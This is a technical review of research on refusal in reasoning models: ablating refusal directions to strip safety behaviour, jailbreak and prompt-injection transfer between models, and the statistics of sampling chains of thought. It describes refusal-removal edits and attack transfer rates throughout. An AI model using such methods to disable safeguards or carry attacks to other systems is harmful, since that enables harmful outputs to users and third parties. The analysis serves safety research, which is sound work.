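Every figure in the table comes from removing a single direction, so the number of dimensions removed can't explain the differences between them. In Gemma-2-9B, the best direction derived from one kind of refusal flipped 14% of refusals, while the direction derived from a mix of kinds flipped 81%. The choice of requests used to derive each direction can explain this gap. The low figures are also partly due to the broad test set, since a direction derived from safety requests is unlikely to affect refusals of incomplete requests. Joad and colleagues report that such a direction did sharply reduce refusals on safety-related sets.

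Joad and colleagues didn't test any reasoning models, so their lesson for those models is about method. Before concluding that a model resists ablation of one direction, a researcher should estimate the direction from a wide range of refusals. A narrow range probably wasn't the problem in Reblitz-Richardson's end-of-prompt test on GPT-OSS-20B, because the requests used to estimate that direction already covered many categories.

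Finding two different directions does not show that both must be ablated to remove refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared their end-of-prompt and CoT directions layer by layer and found generally low cosine similarity. They suggest that several directions contribute to refusal. Yet ablating either one removed most refusals on the 487 test prompts in all four models. This could happen if the directions act in sequence, so that blocking an early step prevents the later one, or if refusal requires both directions at once.

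Refusal can also depend on one direction even when many parts of a model contribute to it. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal to the attention heads that write it, which are components that move information between tokens. It took 67 heads to account for 80% of the measured effect. Editing out one direction still eliminated refusal, presumably because all these heads write along it.

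### Older and newer open models

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, by Richard Young, is a larger comparison that tests whether newer open models retain refusal better than their predecessors. Young compared five pairs of releases, one each from the Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families and two from Qwen, the second with much smaller models. Young applied three or four direction-based removal methods to each model, plus one that optimises the weights without estimating a direction. An automated search tried 100 settings per method, and Young kept the one that left the fewest refusals on a development set, within a limit on how much the edit could change the model's first token on harmless prompts. A classifier then counted refusals on 972 other harmful prompts.

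The table shows how many percentage points more refusal the newer model kept. The direction-based column averages over methods.

| Pair | Unedited models | Direction-based removal | Optimised removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, small models | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

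After direction-based removal, refusal rates in newer models ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than in older ones. The unedited OLMo models refused about equally often, so the whole gap between them appeared during removal. The newer small Qwen model refused 17 points more often than the older one after removal, but it had already refused 16 points more often before.

Young used greedy decoding, with one output per prompt, and switched reasoning off for every model, so the models worked like chat models. The study is therefore good evidence on how much ablation results vary between open models, but not on how refusal behaves in a model that reasons before answering.

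It does measure how much the result changes when the whole procedure is run again, which the ablation studies on reasoning models leave out. The search for settings starts from random choices, so a second search can produce a different edited model. Young repeated the search with a new seed for all ten combinations of method and model in the small Qwen pair. The refusal rate changed in every case, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. With the first seed, the newer small model appeared to keep 14.2 points more refusal after optimised removal, but this difference fell to 0.0 with the second seed.

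From the ten differences d, Young estimated the run-to-run standard deviation of one result as

σ = √(Σd² / 2n)

With n = 10, this gives 9.2 points. A comparison between an older and a newer model involves two searches, so its standard deviation is 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points. By this measure, a difference has to exceed about twice that, or 26 points, to stand out, and only 5 of the 16 differences in the four larger pairs do. Testing thousands of prompts would not lower this threshold, because every prompt goes to the same two edited models.

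Run-to-run variation also affects how much the pairs seem to disagree with one another. Young summarises the disagreement with I², the share of the variation between results that exceeds what their errors would produce by chance. For k results with effects x and standard errors s,

Q = Σ (x − x̄)² / s²  and  I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

where x̄ is the weighted average, and I² is set to zero if the formula gives a negative number. The four larger pairs have direction-based effects of 10.7, 4.7, 36.9 and −1.2 points, with an average of 12.8. Including run-to-run variation, each has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Q is then about 15, against the 3 that chance alone would produce on average, so I² is (15 − 3)/15, or 80%.

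If the standard errors account only for the sampling of prompts, I² rises to 99% or more, because nearly every difference then looks real. If run-to-run variation shrinks as refusal rates approach 0% or 100%, which is plausible, I² falls to 46%. It falls to 20% when the effects are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). All these calculations use the same results from the individual models. A low I² here doesn't show that the pairs behave alike, because large standard errors also lower I², and four pairs are too few to estimate it well.

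The averages hide variation between prompt sets and removal methods. In the Gemma pair, the 4.7-point increase combines a 49.3-point rise on 200 malicious-code prompts that Young compiled with a 6.8-point fall on 772 prompts from public test sets. Qwen2.5-32B still refused 47.4% of prompts after one direction-based method and 3.9% after another, a wider gap than any between older and newer releases in the direction-based averages. Removal may also look incomplete because the search for an effective edit was limited. Other people's edited versions of the newer OLMo model refused as little as 0.7% of the prompts, compared with 10.8% for Young's best version.

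### Why the samples cannot separate the explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why ablation might work better in some reasoning models than in others. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model to produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't function as deliberation. Their evidence is that refusal tends to take shape early in the CoT in the distilled Llama model and more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI also trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies, which might make its refusals harder to remove. Size and architecture could also matter.

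The ablation results don't separate distilled models from those trained with reinforcement learning. On the 24 hardest prompts, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.52 and 0.56 with the two directions, and Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, scored 0.50 and 0.60. The two DeepSeek distillations had the same teacher but scored 0.29 and 0.82 with the end-of-prompt direction. They have different base models, so the base model may matter as much as how a model learned to reason.

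The evidence that deliberative safety training makes ablation much harder is also weak. If it did, ablation should be much harder on GPT-OSS-20B than on Qwen3-8B, which had no reinforcement learning of its own, but on these prompts it isn't. The training could still have an effect that some other difference between the models cancels out.

| Model | Learned to reason by | Trained to reason about safety policies | Parameters | Network |
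|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | None documented | 8 billion | Dense |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | None documented | 7 billion | Dense |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | None documented | 8 billion | Dense |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reinforcement learning | Yes | 20 billion | Mixture of experts |

GPT-OSS-20B differs from the other three models in every column. It is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the network (4 of 32 blocks per layer), whereas a dense network uses all its parameters. Any result found only in GPT-OSS-20B would fit all four explanations equally well, and more prompts or samples would not help tell them apart. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that size alone could explain the contrast they see.

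Architecture is the only factor with some direct evidence, though it comes from models running without reasoning. The Gemma and OLMo models that Young tested rescale each block's output before adding it to the activations, which restores part of an ablated direction. Correcting one of the removal methods for this rescaling lowered refusal by a further 19.9 points in the newer Gemma model and 4.2 in the older one, but it also badly damaged the newer model's abilities. A model can therefore seem to resist ablation because of its architecture, regardless of its safety training.

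Changing one of these factors at a time would separate their effects. Reblitz-Richardson proposes training a deliberative variant of a single base model, or testing several sizes within one family. The gap between the two DeepSeek distillations suggests that such experiments would need repeating on more than one base model.

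## Attacks carried unchanged from one model to another

Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated refusal in four reasoning models, computing new directions and searching for the best layer in each. In a transfer test, the experimenter instead fixes the attack before running it on the second model. A success then can't come from tuning the attack to that model, and the two models must share something specific, so transfer is a stricter test than repeating the method on each model. A failure is harder to interpret, because the second model may have the same weakness but need a slightly different attack to expose it.

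### Why prompts can transfer when directions don't

For a refusal direction, transfer is often not even defined. An activation in Distill-Llama-8B contains 4,096 numbers and one in Distill-Qwen-7B contains 3,584, so a direction from the first can't be subtracted from an activation in the second. Matching lengths would not be enough either. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proves this for two simple networks that give the same output for every input. The first computes an internal vector φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x). The second stores the same information in other coordinates, as Q⁻¹φ(x), and makes up for it by using Qᵀw in place of w. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. Adding a vector δ to the internal vector changes the outputs by

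w·δ in the first network and w·(Qδ) in the second.

These are equal only if Q leaves the component along w unchanged. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging vector of its length for the first network, δ is as likely to push the second network in the opposite direction as in the intended one. The average size of its effect is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first network, where H is the dimension of the vectors. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%.

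Trained models are not random rotations of each other, but the paper's experiments support the same conclusion. One experiment used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the input image designed to fool one classifier fooled the others almost as well, but changes to internal layers rarely did. For language models, the researchers optimised soft prompts, which are learned vectors used in place of word vectors. They repeated the attack five times on each of eight models. The resulting prompts almost never worked on another model with the same vector length, except when the two models' internal coordinates were already closely aligned. A base model and its fine-tuned descendant might be such a pair, so a direction from Llama-3.1-8B could conceivably work in Distill-Llama-8B, but that would be little evidence that it works in unrelated models.

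Refusal directions can still help explain why prompts transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* studies short nonsense strings that attackers append to a request. It relates the strings' success on new models to the geometry of the refusal direction, including how strongly the request activates that direction without the string. The same text can push two models away from refusal even if they represent refusal in different coordinates.

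### Attack strength and model similarity

In the 2026 conference paper *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues tested when jailbreak prompts transfer between models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing over 10,000 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 open models. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families and had between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. All 20 were chat models, so the study provides no direct evidence about reasoning models.

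A judge model scored the responses, and a prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten responses. To measure similarity, the researchers ran about 10,000 harmless instructions through both models and recorded an activation for each. For every instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then compared the two sets of neighbours. A similarity of 0.4 means that the two sets share roughly 40 of the 100 neighbours. Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change which instructions are neighbours, so two models could have a similarity of 1 even if a direction from one didn't work in the other.

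Attacks were more likely to transfer when they were stronger on the source model and when the two models were more similar. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) described the correlation with similarity as loose, though no highly similar pair had low transfer. The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which leaves 15 pairs. Models from the same family were also more similar to each other, so the correlation may partly reflect shared training data or safety training. An audience member objected that a model would look almost identical on harmless instructions before and after refusal training, yet refuse very differently, and Angell didn't dispute this.

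Prompts that give the model a persona transferred far more often than prompts that disguise the request with a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language attacks exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on features specific to one model.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers made some models more similar and measured transfer again. In three student-teacher pairs, they trained a smaller student model on a larger teacher's answers to harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student had written itself, because fine-tuning tends to erode refusal. Similarity between Qwen2.5-14B and its teacher, the largest Gemma 2 model, rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and the other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. For prompts whose strength on the student was above a threshold, average success on the teacher rose in all three pairs, at every threshold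 from 0.5 to 0.9. Angell called the gain on the fixed set of prompts "a little bit marginal", although it was larger for larger models. Attacks optimised on the student gained more, with a relative increase of around 50% or higher in the larger pairs.

The transfer rate on the fixed set rose even though no prompt became more effective against the teacher. Training changed only the student, which changed which prompts passed the threshold. One role-play attack, for example, had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5-7B but was much weaker on its teacher, Llama-3.1-8B. After training, the student resisted it too. When an attack like this drops out of the average, the transfer rate rises. The experiment does show that the student became a better guide to its teacher's weaknesses, which supports the link between similarity and transfer. The attacks optimised on the student are new prompts,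 so their gain could also reflect better attacks.

The study also shows how misleading a single output can be. For most prompts, all ten responses received the same score, but nearly one in five prompts had at least one response with the lowest possible score and another with the highest.

### The same opening sentence in two reasoning models

Angell and colleagues' results suggest that models with a common teacher may share weaknesses. Yamaguchi and colleagues found some evidence of this in reasoning models. They took opening sentences from CoTs that Distill-Llama-8B had written, placed each one at the start of that model's CoT for the same request, and had the model complete the reasoning and answer 15 times. They then repeated this with the same sentences on Distill-Qwen-7B, which also learned from DeepSeek-R1.

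Across 28 openings for six requests, the correlation between the source and target models' mean StrongREJECT scores is 0.95, calculated from the researchers' reported figures. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning had mean scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on the source model, and 1.00 and 0.13 on the target.

The scores themselves matched less well than their ranking. The target scored higher on 20 of the 28 openings and lower on three, averaging 0.51 against the source's 0.41. One opening scored 0.18 on the source and 0.58 on the target. Small gaps mean little with 15 samples, because an opening that leads to compliance 18% of the time would still produce 15 refusals in a row about one time in twenty. But the overall pattern fits with Distill-Qwen-7B refusing less often in general.

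No baseline has the target write its own opening for these requests. Comparing openings partly makes up for this, since the request stays the same and only the first sentence differs. The choice of requests is a bigger limitation. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately studied requests that Distill-Llama-8B refused after some CoTs and answered after others, so the opening could affect the outcome more than usual. The correlation of 0.95 doesn't apply to requests that a model nearly always refuses.

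They suggest that both models learned the same associations between openings and refusal from DeepSeek-R1, but acknowledge that they haven't tested this directly. They propose running openings from Distill-Qwen-7B on Distill-Llama-8B, or trying the openings on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Both tests would be useful, but success in either would also fit a simpler explanation, that some openings already lean towards refusing or answering and any capable model would continue in the same direction.

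Testing the openings on a model with a different teacher would separate the two explanations. Qwen3-8B would be convenient because Yamaguchi and colleagues had already sampled it. If the openings worked just as well there, the shared teacher would not be needed to explain the result. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an opening in DeepSeek's style might look out of place in another model's CoT. The best comparison would use two models with the same base and different teachers, and give each model openings in both teachers' styles.

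### Reading a source-by-target matrix

With more than two models, researchers can arrange transfer results in a matrix. Each row is a source model, each column is a target, and each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) when attacks developed on the source run unchanged on the target. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) has a complete matrix for five models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner:

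| Source | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Grok-3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 100% | 76% | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 90% | 100% | 84% | 78% | 82% |
| Grok-3 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 86% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 100% |

Each row shows how widely one model's attacks work, and each column shows how vulnerable one model is to attacks from elsewhere. Transfer is high throughout the matrix, averaging 85.6% outside the diagonal, but the differences between models could all be chance. Without the diagonal, column averages range from 82.5% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 88% for Qwen3 and Grok-3. The percentage in every cell is an even number, which suggests 50 prompts per cell. If the true rate were 85.6% everywhere, cells of that size would vary with a standard deviation of about 5.0 points,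 close to the actual 5.4.

A value of 100% on the diagonal usually means that the experimenters searched until they found an attack that worked, or kept only the attacks that did. It doesn't show how often those attacks would work again. Suppose two identical models comply with each of 1,000 attack prompts in 10% of samples. A researcher who samples once per prompt from the first model finds about 100 successes, then runs those prompts once on the second model and gets about ten. A second run on the first model would also have produced about ten, so the drop doesn't show that 90% of the attacks failed to transfer.

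*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark in which language models attack AI agents, replayed the input sequences from 62 successful attacks, running each sequence three times on each of three models. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials on the model where they had originally succeeded and in 11.8% of trials on the other models. The 11.8% should be compared with 67.2% rather than with 100%. The 67.2% may itself understate the original attacks' success rate, because the replay sent each input to a fresh session.

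Transfer also depended heavily on direction. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Without the GPT-5.4 attacks on Gemini, the average transfer rate falls from 11.8% to 5.4%. One explanation is that an attack has to be strong to beat a robust model, which fits Angell and colleagues' finding about strength. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a matrix that includes several reasoning models. Attacks found on o3 transferred unusually well, while o3-mini was among the easiest targets. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research with its own tests, found that several attacks even did better on the target models than on the models used to create them.

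Some of the asymmetry can come from the way researchers calculate the rate. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) uses a common definition:

transfer from i to j = (attacks that succeed on both i and j) / (attacks that succeed on i)

If 20 of 100 attacks succeed on model A, 50 succeed on model B and 15 succeed on both, the transfer rate is 75% from A to B (15 of 20) and 30% from B to A (15 of 50), although the overlap is the same. That study also drew only one response from each target for its matrix, so both the overlap and the transfer rates depend on single outputs.

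A matrix also needs a row with no attack. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that authorise payments, ran every attack on all 14 models. At the middle difficulty levels, 83 of 2,809 attacks defeated at least one model, and none defeated more than five. At another level, where the agent's own instructions told it to comply, 386 of the 853 multi-turn attacks defeated at least one model, and 13 defeated all but one. Most of that apparent transfer came from the instructions rather than the attacks. The same problem can arise in refusal studies. Distill-Llama-8B refused fewer than half of Yamaguchi and colleagues' test prompts with no attack at all, so even a useless attack would seem to transfer well to it on similar prompts.

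### Results across families of reasoning models

The evidence on reasoning models varies widely with the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised attack strings on Qwen3-4B and ran them on seven other models. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, so the test doesn't measure refusal directly. On Qwen3-235B, strings optimised for one task worked in 24.4% of cases and strings optimised for many tasks worked in 29.6%. On the version of that model that reasons at length, the rates were 21.7% and 22.3%. They were below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so belonging to the same family as Qwen3-4B made far more difference than reasoning did.

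In other tests, attacks transferred easily between developers' models. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that prompts transferred between Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 91% and 90% of the time in the two directions on one set of questions. Transfer between Qwen2.5-Max and OpenAI's o4-mini was more limited. The prompts started from general-knowledge questions, so these rates may not hold for harmful requests. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on Qwen2.5-14B, a chat model, and found substantial transfer to several open models from other families but only 20.8% transfer to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The filters around a closed model may explain part of that gap.

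Some apparent transfer comes from people adapting an attack to each model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which participants could see what worked on one model and rework it for the next, and warns that this may inflate the transfer results. Zhao and colleagues report that one class of prompt attack succeeded on several closed reasoning models. This shows that the method works widely, but not that any particular prompt would work on all of them, because a method can produce a different prompt for each model.

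## Sampling the reasoning and the answer separately

The opening sentences that worked on both DeepSeek distillations came from requests that Distill-Llama-8B refuses after some CoTs and answers after others. Yamaguchi and colleagues found these requests by sampling five CoTs per request and five answers per CoT, as they did to choose prompts for their refusal directions. Statisticians call this a nested design, because each answer belongs to one CoT and each CoT to one request. It separates variation that arises during the reasoning from variation that arises afterwards. Yang and colleagues' fixed-CoT conditions couldn't separate the two, because they had one CoT and one answer per request.

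### Five CoTs and five answers each

Yamaguchi and colleagues analyzed 2,446 prompts. They took 1,946 requests from their ablation work and added 500 borderline ones because some models, especially GPT-OSS-20B, refused much of the original set. They kept the temperature at 0.6 and top-p at 0.95, and dropped the few CoTs that exceeded the token limit. They scored each response using StrongREJECT on the answer alone, without the CoT.

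They then computed two standard deviations for every prompt: the first over all of the prompt's outputs (up to 25), and the second over the five answers to each CoT, then averaged across the prompt's CoTs. The table gives the averages over all prompts.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and CoT fixed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 0.51 |
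| Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.07 |

In all four models, refusal varied less between answers to the same CoT than between answers to different ones, which suggests that the CoT affects whether the model refuses. If a model decided whether to refuse before it began to reason, the variation would be the same in both cases. Yamaguchi and colleagues call the CoT's influence causal, and the design supports that claim. The model samples its CoTs at random from the same prompt, as in a randomised experiment, so a real difference in refusal between CoTs has to come from their text.

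As they point out, low variation doesn't show that a model decides early, because it could decide during the CoT whether to refuse and still reach the same verdict every time. The low variation for GPT-OSS-20B (0.045) is therefore no evidence that it decides early.

Part of the drop is an artefact of group size. Even if the CoT made no difference, five answers would vary less on average than 25, because a small group is more likely to miss a rare outcome. For yes-or-no scores, I calculate that the ratio would then be about 0.9 if compliance and refusal were equally likely, and about 0.4 if one were very rare. The three distilled models have ratios between 0.51 and 0.62, so their averages alone aren't enough to show that the CoT matters. GPT-OSS-20B's ratio of 0.07 is far too low to be an artefact. Shuffling each prompt's outputs among its CoTs and recomputing the second standard deviation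 would be a simple check, but Yamaguchi and colleagues don't report one.

Individual prompts give much stronger evidence. Every model had some prompts whose outputs split almost evenly between compliance and refusal overall but hardly varied once the CoT was fixed. With five CoTs, two or three always led to compliance and the others always to refusal. If the CoT made no difference, a given prompt would produce this pattern less than once in a million tries. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 such prompts each for Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

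### Variances add, standard deviations don't

The law of total variance gives the share of the variation that comes from the CoT. Let Y be 1 if an output complies and 0 if it refuses, let q be the compliance probability after a particular CoT, and let p be the average of q over all the CoTs the model might write. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | CoT)] + Var(E[Y | CoT])

which for a yes-or-no outcome becomes

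p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

The first term on the right is the variation among answers to the same CoT, and the second is the variation between CoTs. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, splits the variance in whether answers are correct the same way.

Suppose a model writes one of two CoTs with equal probability, and complies 20% of the time after the first and 80% after the second. It complies half the time overall, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variance within each CoT is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the variance between them is 0.3² = 0.09, so the CoT accounts for 36% of the total. Standard deviations don't add this way. Fixing the CoT lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.4, and a reader could easily mistake that 20% drop for the CoT's share of the variance.

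Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged standard deviations over prompts, and the share of variance due to the CoT can't be recovered from that average. In Distill-Llama-8B, fixing the CoT roughly halves the average. If it halved the standard deviation on every prompt, the variance within CoTs would be a quarter of the total, and the CoT would account for 75%. But the average would also halve if fixing the CoT removed all the variation on half of the prompts and none on the rest, and then the CoT would account for only 50%. Averaging the variances instead would avoid the problem and need no new data.

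The variance within CoTs also includes more than changes between refusal and compliance. Two compliant answers can get different StrongREJECT scores if one is vaguer, and random errors by the judge add to the same variance. *Brittlebench* (2026) rewords each question several times and splits the variance between questions and rewordings, but it has only one run per rewording, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from run-to-run noise. Similarly, a refusal study with many CoTs and one answer to each couldn't separate the effect of the CoT from variation between answers to the same CoT.

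### When 25 outputs carry the information of five

Suppose a prompt's five CoTs have mean scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation within any of them. Distill-Llama-8B produced exactly these scores on one request, with ten answers per CoT. With five answers per CoT, there are 25 outputs and 10 of them comply, so the estimated compliance probability is 0.4. Treating the outputs as independent gives a standard error of

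√(0.4 × 0.6 / 25) ≈ 0.10

But once the first answer to a CoT is known, the other four add nothing. The model has in effect given five independent results, and the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 5) ≈ 0.22

The 95% Wilson interval widens from 23–59% to 12–77%. Drawing a thousand more answers to the same five CoTs wouldn't narrow it.

Most cases fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the answers to one CoT are. It is the variance between CoTs divided by the total variance, so it is 0.36 in the two-CoT example and 1 in this one. With m answers per CoT, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

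1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the number of independent outputs that would be equally informative. For 25 outputs from five CoTs and a compliance probability of 0.4:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 12.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 6.3 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.22 |

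The same issue arises in ordinary benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, and also warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent. For an average over many prompts, the standard error can be calculated from the spread of the per-prompt means. This accounts for any dependence among a prompt's outputs, provided the prompts themselves are independent. The design effect matters most for claims about a single prompt, such as that a model refuses it 40% of the time.

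For a fixed number of outputs, a fresh CoT for every answer gives the most precise estimate of a prompt's compliance probability. Two things count in favour of reusing CoTs. At least some need two or more answers, or the two sources of variation can't be separated, and an extra answer is often much cheaper than a new CoT. If writing a CoT costs c times as much as writing an answer, the most economical number of answers per CoT is

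√(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

With c = 10 and ρ = 0.36, this gives about four answers per CoT. With ρ = 0.95, the result falls below one, so a single answer per CoT is best. A small pilot run could estimate ρ before the main experiment.

### Resampling from each sentence

The nested design shows that the CoT matters but not which part of it. To find out, Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method that *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced for mathematics. They keep the first few sentences of a CoT and have the model write the rest of the reasoning and an answer many times. They then repeat this with one more sentence kept each time to see where the outcomes stop varying.

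Interrupting the reasoning and making the model answer at once takes less compute than resampling, which lets the reasoning continue. Bogdan and colleagues tried both methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with 100 samples per sentence. Sentences that carried out calculations seemed to matter most when they forced an answer, but sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when they let the reasoning continue. A plan can make a later calculation almost inevitable, but a model forced to answer straight after the plan hasn't done the calculation yet. Forcing an answer can therefore miss a sentence's effect on later reasoning, which resampling captures.

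Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled ten rollouts from every prefix, using 32 prompts in each of two models. In Distill-Llama-8B, the variation fell sharply within the first few sentences, and often collapsed after the first one. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole CoT. Averaging can produce a gradual decline from CoTs that each change suddenly at different points, but they also plotted individual CoTs for three prompts per model, and those from GPT-OSS-20B changed gradually too.

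The prompt selection limits how far this result extends. Each prompt needed a standard deviation of at least 0.43 over all its outputs and at most 0.03 within its CoTs. This largely guaranteed high variation at the start of the curve and almost none at the end, so the experiment could show only how variation changed in between. The prompts are also unusual, since GPT-OSS-20B's average standard deviation of 0.045 means that no more than about a tenth of its prompts can reach 0.43.

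In Distill-Llama-8B, the selection also excludes prompts on which answers to the same CoT differ. There must be many of these, since the average standard deviation within CoTs is 0.108. On such prompts, the score can still vary after the reasoning ends, so the first sentence of the reasoning doesn't always determine it.

The comparison between the two models also uses different prompts for each, because few requests are likely to draw a mix of refusals and compliance from both. The examples for Distill-Llama-8B include a request for help with identity theft, while those for GPT-OSS-20B include a request for a social media post against surrogacy. A borderline request may leave a model more to deliberate about. The plots also show position as a share of the CoT, so the first sentence comes 2% of the way through a CoT of 50 sentences and 20% of the way through a CoT of five. If GPT-OSS-20B writes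 shorter CoTs on these prompts, its outcomes would seem to settle later than they would if position were counted in sentences. A fairer comparison would count sentences and run both models on the same prompts, chosen because each model sometimes refuses them and sometimes complies.

### Do other studies find the same pattern?

Ri and colleagues also sampled eight CoTs per prompt and eight answers per CoT, but they cut each CoT at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length and made the model answer from there. For each cut CoT they computed 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight answers. This measure would average 0.875 if each answer were equally likely to be a refusal or not. All four of their models, including GPT-OSS-20B, scored below 0.2 with just the first 20% of the CoT. They conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

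This result and the gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Ri and colleagues didn't select prompts for variation, and most prompts probably lead to one outcome whatever the CoT. If 80% of prompts were like that and the other 20% were still coin flips, the average would be 0.175. A low average can include a minority of prompts that settle late, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately picked prompts from that minority. Low variation after a cut also shows only that the model answers consistently when stopped there. It might give the opposite answer just as consistently after finishing the CoT.

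Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found signs of such a late change. They trained a simple classifier to estimate a model's likelihood of refusing from its activations, and applied it at every token of the CoT. The models they studied include both DeepSeek distillations. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly at the tokens that close the CoT. Better-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the models refused more often. Suppressing a small set of attention heads that lowered the estimate at the closing tokens also reduced harmful answers, so processing at the end of the CoT affects the outcome.

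Distill-Llama-8B's first sentence settles whether it will refuse, yet the refusal signal survives until the last sentence. One possible explanation is that the first sentence commits the model to a line of reasoning that ends in compliance, even though it would still refuse if interrupted halfway. Resampling would then show an early decision, while the classifier and forced answers would both show a late one. Another possible explanation is that the classifier partly detects harmful subject matter. Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones, so a high estimate may mean only that the model recognises the request as harmful. They didn't resample outcomes from points along the CoT. Comparing the signal between CoTs for the same prompt that lead to refusal and those that lead to compliance would help separate the two explanations.

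Other studies also found early signals of the final answer, though these don't necessarily show an early decision. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, cut CoTs after each sentence and generated a new answer. A simple classifier could use activations after 20 sentences to predict the safety of an answer up to 50 sentences later. For Distill-Llama-8B, it reached an F1 score of 58 on one test set, against 26 for guessing, where 100 would mean finding every safe answer without a false alarm. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar early signal of whether a model will call an external tool.

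Refusal can be predictable early even if the CoT has a large effect on it. Before a model samples its first token, its activations are the same for every output to a given prompt, so a classifier that reads them can estimate the prompt's compliance probability but can't tell which of 25 outputs will refuse. Ri and colleagues' classifier read the activation at the first token of the CoT, when the outputs had barely begun to diverge, so its task was mostly to distinguish between prompts. The nested design instead compares outputs to the same prompt.

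The text of the CoT often has little effect on whether the model refuses. Ri and colleagues looked for points where the text swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and sampled 100 forced answers on each side of the swing. Only 15% to 34% of CoTs contained a swing. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to the answers, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of answers already agreed. Most of the swings that did make a significant difference moved the answers in the direction the text suggested. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that once a model's reasoning turns harmful, the answer tends to become more harmful and rarely recovers.

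### A single temperature

Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled every model at the same temperature and top-p, so their results don't show how the split between reasoning and answer changes with either setting. This matters most for GPT-OSS-20B, because Ri and colleagues list its published defaults as a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, both higher than the values in the nested experiment.

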